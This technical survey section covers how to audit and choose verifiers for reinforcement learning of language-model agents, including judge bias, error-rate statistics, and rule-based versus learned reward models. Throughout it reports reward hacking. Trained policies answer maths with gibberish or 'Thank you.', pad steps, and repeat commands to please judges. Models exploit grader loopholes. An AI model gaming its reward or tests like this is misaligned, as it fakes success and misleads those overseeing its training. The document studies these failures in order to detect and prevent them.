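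A cleaner example of a policy exploiting the verifier itself comes from mathematics. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the product of a process reward model's step scores as the entire reward. As mentioned earlier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way reached 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% when trained on outcomes. Accuracy was 71.0% when they used the product only for questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, and the outcome reward otherwise. A model with 7 billion parameters lost only 0.3 points even without this safeguard.

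They then scored the small model's answers with a process reward model not used in training. The policy trained on step scores alone averaged a score of 0.51 from the model used in its training and 0.03 from the independent one. A policy trained with their own method, which gives each step separate credit and uses the process reward model only when all answers fail, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both policies answered less than 2% of these hard questions correctly. Most of the first policy's higher score under the training verifier was therefore specific to that verifier, as we would expect if the policy had learned to trigger that verifier's errors.

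An agent has more ways to do this than a model writing a single answer, because it can also repeat actions. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), part of the step reward depends on whether a judge thinks the agent is following a good workflow, such as repeatedly fixing its code and retrying. The agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The researchers therefore added programmatic checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar behavior. These checks can only subtract from the reward, so the agent can't earn anything by learning to pass them.

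## How can disagreement be measured on an agent's own steps?

Training logs alone can't show how often a verifier accepts wrong steps. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a yes/no verifier that accepts every correct answer. The verifier gives the same scores whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so training runs the same way and leaves the same logs. To measure that rate, someone has to check a sample of steps with an oracle or the best available substitute.

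### An audit of 400 steps

1. Freeze the current policy and run it on fresh tasks from the training mix.
2. Pick steps at random, whether the verifier accepted or rejected them. If the verifier helps choose the agent's moves during training, also sample runs without that help.
3. Have an exact solver, a stronger judge or a person score each step without seeing the verifier's score.
4. Report the false-positive rate among wrong steps and the false-negative rate among right steps, each with an interval.
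5. Repeat this during training.

*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring these rates at the start and end of training. It also cites a study in which policies began to exploit planted judge biases after 68 to 478 steps, so an audit every 25 or 50 steps would be much more useful.

Suppose the audit finds 20 disagreements in 400 independent steps, an estimated rate of 5%. The Wilson interval, which works well for small proportions, is

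$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

With $\hat p=0.05$, $n=400$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. If the agent got 360 of the steps right, the two kinds of error might look like this:

| | Steps | Errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps rejected | 360 | 8 | 2.2% | 1.1% to 4.3% |
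| Wrong steps accepted | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| All steps | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

Youden's index is then 0.68, with an interval of about 0.52 to 0.80. The verifier misses almost a third of the agent's mistakes, which the 5% figure doesn't show.

The verifier's false-positive rate gets harder to measure as the agent improves. If 99% of the agent's steps are correct, a sample of 400 contains only about four wrong ones. If the verifier accepts one of those four, the confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 5% to 70%.

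### Steps from the same run

The interval is too narrow if many of the steps come from the same run, because a verifier that errs on one step of a run is more likely to err on the others. For example, a verifier that accepts a wrong Sudoku digit can then reject several right ones because of it, and a customer's unusual request can confuse a judge on every turn of the conversation.

If each run contributes $m$ steps and the errors within a run have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent steps is

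$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 runs of 20 steps and a correlation of 0.2 between steps in the same run, the 400 steps give as much information as about 83 independent ones. The interval widens to between 2% and 12%, so we can no longer tell whether the verifier's rate of disagreement with the oracle is below the agent's 10% error rate.

The correlation can be much higher. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group produced by a small Qwen model in response to one maths question. The correlation of verifier errors within a group was 0.53, so eight answers give only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain some of the correlation, but the interval widens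 whatever the cause. The correlation between steps of an agent's run may differ, since these groups are repeated answers to the same question.

The simplest remedy is to audit one random step from each of 400 runs on different tasks. If long runs should count for more, we can sample runs in proportion to their length. If that many runs would be too expensive, we can audit several steps per run and compute the confidence interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole runs instead of single steps. If several runs attempt the same task, the bootstrap should resample whole tasks.

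### Judges that approve too much

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates for judges of agents. They collected about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Multimodal models judged from the screenshots and actions whether each run had succeeded, and scripts with access to the environment served as the oracle. The table shows four of the 14 verifiers.

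| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 0.64 |

Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". It appeared even when the verifier and the agent came from different model families, and it was worse for weaker verifiers and stronger agents. Majority voting hardly helped, because it can't correct an error when the most common verdict is wrong. On failed web runs, a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time.

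In their remedy, the model first describes what success would look like, based on the task and the opening screenshot, and then judges the run. With this change, GPT-4.1 Mini rejected 65% of failures instead of 40%, while still accepting 92% of successes. Feedback from the ordinary verifier during runs raised a web agent's success rate from 45% to 46%, while feedback from the two-step verifier raised it to 54%.

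The oracle scripts had faults too. They accepted some runs in which an agent that was told to buy the cheapest product bought the first search result without comparing prices, so a stricter judge could be marked wrong for correctly rejecting those runs. Andrade and colleagues repaired the clear errors in the web benchmark. In any audit, checking some of the disputed steps by hand is worthwhile before attributing the disagreement to verifier error.

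Later work shows that judges can also err toward rejection. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each verifier and task.

### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

Accuracy depends on how often the agent succeeds, even if the verifier's error rates stay fixed. In the same study, Gemini 2.0 accepted 96% of successes and rejected 42% of failures. At those rates, its accuracy would be 54% for an agent that succeeds 22% of the time and 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Youden's index would be 0.38 in both cases.

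A verifier's error rates can also change with the agent. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without seeing the reference answers. As mentioned earlier, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68% to 17%. Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier in both cases, and it caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared the models on problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's failures did not simply come from harder problems.

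The weaker models' mistakes were easier to spot because their solutions contradicted themselves more often. The stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The verifier had more trouble recognising right answers on hard problems, partly because it worked out its own solution and got it wrong.

This compares different models, and a single model might change less during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracks the criteria that a verifier newly credits during training and measures what share of this new credit is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge of medical answers. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A benchmark made from the starting policy's answers could not have shown the rise under the weak judge.

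Testing on the current policy can mislead too, if we compare the verifier with the wrong target. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where success requires several things, such as a correct answer in the correct format. They measure a format checker by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. If a share $q$ of the failures have the right format, an exact format checker has

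$$\text{AUC}=1-\frac q2 .$$

In their maths experiment, training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, so the AUC of a perfect format checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely above chance. An agent's step verifier would have the same problem if we judged it by whether whole runs succeed. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each component on its own failures and keeping old failures in the test set when new ones become rare. But if the agent's newer mistakes are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest, the old ones will make the verifier look too good, so it is better to report results on the two sets separately.

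### Do the errors share a feature?

We can use the same 400 steps to check whether the verifier's errors cluster on something the policy could learn to produce. Suppose 14 of the 40 wrong steps are repeated tool calls, and the verifier accepts 10 of those 14 (71%) but 2 of the other 26 (8%). Training could then make repeated calls more common, depending partly on their conditional advantage. If we test many features, some will look suspicious by chance, so we should confirm the pattern on a new sample.

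For graded scores, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use the selection error in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. This is the chance that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs with different true scores, again counting ties as half. For a yes/no verifier it equals $(1-J)/2$, or 0.16 in the 400-step audit. Since only score differences within a state affect the expected update, an agent audit should compare actions proposed in the same state.

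Arunkumar and colleagues trained a small model to explain decisions by access-control rules, for which a program can compute exactly which facts mattered. Explanations scored 0.731 before training. Two separate runs with the exact verifier raised the score to 0.838 and 0.905. Another verifier gave credit whenever the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, even if many were irrelevant. It had a selection error of 0.21, and two runs with it lowered the score to 0.667 and 0.639. An outdated verifier that lacked one rule did no clear harm, and its two runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840. Deleting the most important rule changed 10% of the verifier's decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.04.

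In the main experiments, a given selection error did more harm when the verifier tended to score too high than when it tended to score too low. This difference also appeared in a second implementation, but the damage from crediting irrelevant facts was less than half as large. The audit can therefore help rank verifiers, but it can't predict by how many points a faulty one will reduce performance.

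### Comparing gradients

We can also compute the policy gradient twice on the audited steps, once with the verifier's scores and once with the oracle's, and take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value near 1 means the errors hardly change the gradient's direction, and a negative value means a small update using the verifier's scores would make the agent worse by the oracle's standard.

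A positive cosine doesn't guarantee a good final result. Moya and colleagues give a second test. Let $\bar u_H$ be the average score function of accepted wrong steps and $\bar u_G$ that of accepted right steps. For small updates, the share of accepted steps that are wrong grows exactly when

$$(\bar u_H-\bar u_G)\cdot\hat g>0 .$$

In the Sudoku cell, where the rule accepts the right digit A and the wrong digit C, the two tests give these results:

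| Start | Cosine | Second test | Digit that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, C 0.2 | 0.77 | −0.09 | A |
| A 0.2, C 0.5 | 0.14 | +0.09 | C |

The cosine is positive in both cases, but only the second test shows at the first update that C is gaining on A.

For a language model, a cosine computed from a few hundred steps is mostly noise, and the noise makes the verifier look good. If the score functions of different steps are nearly perpendicular, the cosine mainly reflects how often the verifiers' scores match. The cosine in the 400-step audit would be about 0.97 with raw scores and 0.71 after subtracting each verifier's mean score, whether the errors were random or systematic.

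To avoid this, we can split the audited runs into two halves, compute both gradients on each half, and only multiply gradients from different halves:

$$\frac{\hat g_1\cdot g_2^*}{\sqrt{(\hat g_1\cdot\hat g_2)\,(g_1^*\cdot g_2^*)}} .$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of each product. If a product under the root is negative or close to zero, the sample is too small to estimate the direction. For a large model, 400 steps may well be too few.

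### When there is no oracle

Without an oracle, a second judge can score the same steps, but agreement between the two judges does not measure their accuracy. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of steps. They disagree on 18% of steps if their errors are independent, but on only 11% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The correlated judges agree more often because they make more of the same mistakes, even though they are no more accurate.

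That correlation is the average Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* among nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people per item served as the reference. By the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

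People who know the task should therefore score a random sample of steps, including some on which all the judges agree. Checking only the disputed steps would miss the errors that the judges share. The same sample can be used for the audit-based correction described earlier. We can also insert known mistakes, such as a wrong account number in a tool call, and count how many the verifier accepts. This measures the false-positive rate only for the kinds of mistakes we insert.

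### Signs that bias has taken over

- The verifier's reward rises while audited success stalls or falls. With the verifier that ignored irrelevant facts, Arunkumar and colleagues' model reached a reward of 0.94 on held-out cases while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between training reward and an independent measure of quality, and found that it opens late in training.
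- A growing share of newly rewarded steps is wrong, as with the weak medical judge.
- One habit spreads across unrelated tasks. In Arunkumar and colleagues' two runs, the number of facts cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations got shorter, so monitoring length would not have revealed the padding.
- Most groups get identical scores although the audit still finds mistakes. When the verifier checked only the final decision, 137 of 150 training steps had no learning signal.
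- The split-sample cosine falls towards zero, or the second gradient test turns positive.

Only the spread of a habit and the identical scores are visible without an audit, and both can also occur when the agent is improving. A good agent repeats methods that work, and its groups often get identical scores because every move is right. Either sign is a reason to audit sooner, but an audit is needed to tell whether the verifier is at fault.

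## When is a programmatic verifier better than a learned reward model?

In the first version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use the bound on gradient bias to argue for programmatic verifiers. The bias is at most $G\bar\epsilon$, and a solver can bring the disagreement rate $\bar\epsilon$ close to zero. A learned reward model or a set of sampled continuations makes mistakes that enter every update.

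The argument works for an exact solver, but the bound doesn't depend on where the scores come from. It is smaller for whichever verifier disagrees less with the oracle on the policy's own steps. The rule that checks a Sudoku digit only against its row, column and box is also a program, and in the earlier example it was wrong on 20% of steps. The bound would be smaller for a learned model that is wrong on 5%. The bound also leaves out the kind of error, the share of steps that a verifier can score, and the cost. In the third version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues make a narrower claim, that their method is promising where reliable solvers exist.

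Programmatic verifiers also have an advantage that holds regardless of the bound. Their scores don't depend on how a step is phrased, so the agent can't earn reward by sounding convincing.

### A more accurate checker that trained a worse model

The most direct comparison is of whole answers in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers that decide whether a model's final answer matches a reference answer. It used 8,000 answers and treated GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with human ones, as correct. When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers, mostly because of their format, and rejected more of them when stronger models wrote the answers. On general-science questions, one rule-based checker rejected 53% of correct answers.

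Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either the rules alone or a hybrid in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

| Checker used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.0% |
| Rules | 55.0% |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3% |
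| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned to verify | 55.6% |

Fine-tuning improved the small model on fixed data. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the policy learned to exploit its errors. After about 450 iterations, the policy started answering with a single curly bracket or long stretches of gibberish, and the training reward jumped while the reward according to GPT-4o fell.

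The off-the-shelf model had similar weaknesses. It accepted wrong answers about a quarter of the time when a made-up explanation was added, but the policy never learned to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to learn to, so the 57.3% may not hold for a stronger one.

One learned checker, xVerify-3B, did resist the main kinds of attack, which fooled it about 1% of the time or less. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning makes a checker easier to fool because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning. They recommend rules where these reliably accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and otherwise a hybrid of rules and a learned checker, preferably one that gives direct verdicts.

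### Process reward models as the whole reward

Learned step-level reward models have a worse record. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on competition problems using only a process reward model's scores. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model that small could hardly have solved these problems anyway, so the low accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the training did. But the high reward shows that the process reward model couldn't recognise failed solutions.

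Tiwari and colleagues tried two process reward models, and the policy exploited a different weakness in each. With one it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and with the other it wrote very little, which left few errors to find. The second model had looked safer beforehand, because its score for flawed solutions fell from 0.66 to 0.44 when they searched for token strings that would raise it. A verifier can therefore withstand one kind of attack and still fail in training.

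Other groups report similar failures:

- In *Stop Summation* (2025), one policy learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." to maths problems. Another run collapsed at step 365 even though its reward included an outcome check.
- In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies padded their solutions with extra steps under one way of combining step scores and squeezed everything into a single step under another.
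- In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the policy repeated itself, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. A reward model that tied each step's score to the final outcome avoided this.

Some of these failures can also occur with an exact verifier. For example, if the reward is the average of all step scores, padding a flawed solution with trivial but correct steps raises the reward.

### Programs have loopholes as well

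*Checking the Checkers* collects many cases of faulty programmatic verifiers. In one audit, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the software-engineering tasks. One logic benchmark checked only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, a model trained on such tasks listed the labels instead of finding the rule. Scripts that grade agents' tool use also had loopholes, which some frontier models exploited in up to 22% of cases.

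Programs are easier to repair than learned reward models, though, because a developer can read the code, find the loophole and close it permanently. Repairs to one set of agent graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, and a stricter logic checker kept the training reward in line with the true reward. Fine-tuning judge models on phrases that had fooled them cut false positives during training by more than 90%, but a new search found phrases that still fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

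### Cheap judges that trained well

Learned verifiers do best where rules miss too many correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rules and with a model as the verifier. The choice mattered little when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a lot when they were complex mathematical objects. A general-purpose model agreed with the reference verdicts 95% of the time, and the paper recommends using one rather than a model fine-tuned to verify. That recommendation is consistent with the exploit that Huang and colleagues found.

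Many tasks have no adequate rules for checking answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Language-model judges scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. Three frontier models served as reference judges, used to measure the other judges' agreement and to score the trained models.

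The table shows six of the judges and the medical score of the 8-billion-parameter model after training with each. The Youden's index values are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge used in training | Youden's index | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.58 | 0.45 |
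| Qwen3 8B (judging itself) | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Closer agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict which judge was best for training. Accuracy still accounted for about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of judge in an analysis that excluded the self-judging model.

Very weak judges did harm. When the judge was LFM2 24B, which was barely better than chance, the smallest model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and it ended up writing answers of about one token. The cause of the self-judging model's collapse is unknown.

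Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the available improvement on average across the three subjects. It cost $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, did not repeat runs with controlled seeds, and did not train any model with a reference judge. So we don't know whether training with Opus would have produced a better model.

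The result may not carry over to agents. A rubric score sums about a dozen verdicts, so one wrong verdict changes it only slightly. When a step's score depends on a single verdict, an error reverses it.

### Two invented verifiers

A numerical example shows how much the kind of error can matter. Suppose 60% of an agent's steps are correct, 37% are ordinary mistakes, and 3% are a bad habit, such as declaring a subtask finished without checking it. One verifier randomly rejects 8% of correct steps and makes no other errors. The other's only error is that it always accepts the bad habit.

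Let $h$ be the probability of the habit, and let $a$ be the share of the agent's other steps that are right, at first 62%. One logit controls $h$ in every state, and another controls $a$. If the verifier accepts the habit, a habitual step earns 1 and any other step earns $a$ on average, so the plain policy gradient changes the habit's logit by

$$h(1-h)(1-a)$$

per unit of step size. The habit therefore grows for as long as the agent makes any other mistakes. With random rejections, the habit earns 0 and other steps earn $0.92a$, so the change is $-0.92\,h(1-h)\,a$ and the habit always shrinks.

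| | 8% random false negatives | 3% learnable false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate at the start | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Youden's index at the start | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| Right steps once $a$ reaches 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Right steps after 150 updates if $a$ stays at 62% | 61% | 4% |

The verifier with random errors is the better choice, even though the one with the loophole scores slightly better on both starting measures. The loophole lowers performance by about two percentage points when the agent can learn the task, but when the task is too hard, exploiting the loophole becomes the agent's main behaviour.

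Several things would change this preference:

- **The loophole works only sometimes.** If the verifier accepts the habit with probability $c$, the habit grows only while $c$ is greater than $a$. At $c=0.5$ it shrinks from the first update. This fits the arithmetic experiments, in which a trigger that worked half the time did little harm.
- **The agent never shows the habit.** Training then can't reinforce it.
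- **The agent is already good and the training budget is small.** When all four proposed moves are right, random rejections at this rate still produce unequal scores 28% of the time. The resulting noise could cost more than a rare habit.
- **The rejections aren't random.** If the verifier always rejects one valid method, the agent may never learn the tasks that require it.
- **The developer knows about the habit.** A simple program may be able to catch it.

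Whether a verifier is a program or a learned model doesn't determine which of these errors it makes. The logic checker with the loophole was a program, and some learned reward models err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

### Steps that a program can't score

An exact program may cover only some of the states an agent reaches. If every action in the remaining states gets the same score, the agent learns nothing there. If all states matter equally, a program that covers 30% of them preserves 30% of the exact update. A learned model with a Youden's index of 0.6 that covers all states and makes only random errors preserves 60%.

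Partial coverage can do more harm when it depends on the action. Suppose a rule can check a customer-service agent's tool calls but not its messages. If a valid tool call earns 1 and a message earns 0 because the rule can't score it, the agent learns to call tools when it should ask the customer a question. A developer could avoid this by comparing tool calls only with other tool calls, or by giving each message the average score for that state.

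Outcome checks also can't separate better attempts from worse ones when every attempt at a task fails. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one maths set and 83% in a harder one. One pass of training lowered these shares only to 40% and 78%.

### What the scores cost

A programmatic verifier usually takes more work to write than a learned reward model but less compute to run, although Yuan and colleagues note that running a solver may also require a lot of compute in some tasks.

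Judge models cost more as tasks get longer. A 100-step training run in Plesner and colleagues' study involved about 96,000 answers. At the prices above, scoring them would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. If an agent took 40 steps per task and scoring each step cost as much as scoring one of these answers, the totals would be about $1,700 and $510,000.

Using a judge only where a program fails saves money. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid that added 25.7% to training time. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar design that added 6% to the time per training step and improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

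### Combining the two

The best way to combine a program with a learned model depends on what the program checks. Some programs check a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for correctness, such as whether an answer matches the reference. Such a program should accept the steps that pass and send only the rest to the learned model, as in Huang and colleagues' hybrid.

Suppose the rules reject 14% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. The learned model then accepts 60% of those rejected right answers, but also 5% of wrong ones. False negatives fall from 14% to 5.6%, false positives rise from 0% to 5%, and Youden's index rises only from 0.86 to 0.89. But any wrong answer the learned model accepts now earns full reward.

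Other programs check a necessary condition. In a Sudoku grid without mistakes, for example, the row, column and box rule never rejects the right digit. A program like this should reject every step that fails its check, and the learned model should judge the rest. If the learned model accepts 30% of wrong steps and the program catches half of those, false positives fall to 15%. False negatives don't rise, and the arrangement can't create a new loophole. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a related method for coding, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code.

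VeriGate, proposed by Agrawal and colleagues, falls back to a process reward model when all attempts at a problem fail. This preserves the outcome signal wherever there is one, but the learned model then determines the reward on the hardest problems. It probably scores these least accurately, since it gave many correct solutions low scores on the harder maths set. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a habit gains no advantage if it raises every score in the group by the same amount. This doesn't cover a new habit, because it will at first appear in only some of the attempts.

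A learned verifier can also run programs itself. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use a Python interpreter when checking solutions. When it chose among 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem, it reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They used it to choose and revise answers but not as a training reward, so it is unknown whether a policy trained against it would learn to exploit its errors.

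### Which verifier to use

The table applies when the developer has measured the errors on the current policy's steps. The row on expert models draws on the customer-service experiment described earlier.

| Source of scores | Use it when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | It covers most states the agent reaches, and the steps it prefers lead to success | It may penalize other good routes |
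| Partial rule | It rarely accepts wrong steps, or it only vetoes steps | One loophole may earn rewards on many tasks |
| Expert model as reference | No solver exists, and the expert is clearly better than the agent | It may reject good actions that the expert didn't propose |
| Learned model | Rules miss too many right steps, and its false positives share no habit the agent could learn | The agent may find a habit that the audit missed |
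| Outcome reward alone | Most groups of attempts contain both successes and failures | Learning may be slow on long tasks |
| Program accepts, learned model rechecks rejections | The program is almost always right when it accepts | Any loophole in the learned model earns full reward |
| Program vetoes, learned model judges the rest | The program almost never rejects right steps | The learned model's other loopholes remain |
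| Outcome reward, with a learned model when all attempts fail | Many groups contain no success | The learned model has most influence where it is least reliable |
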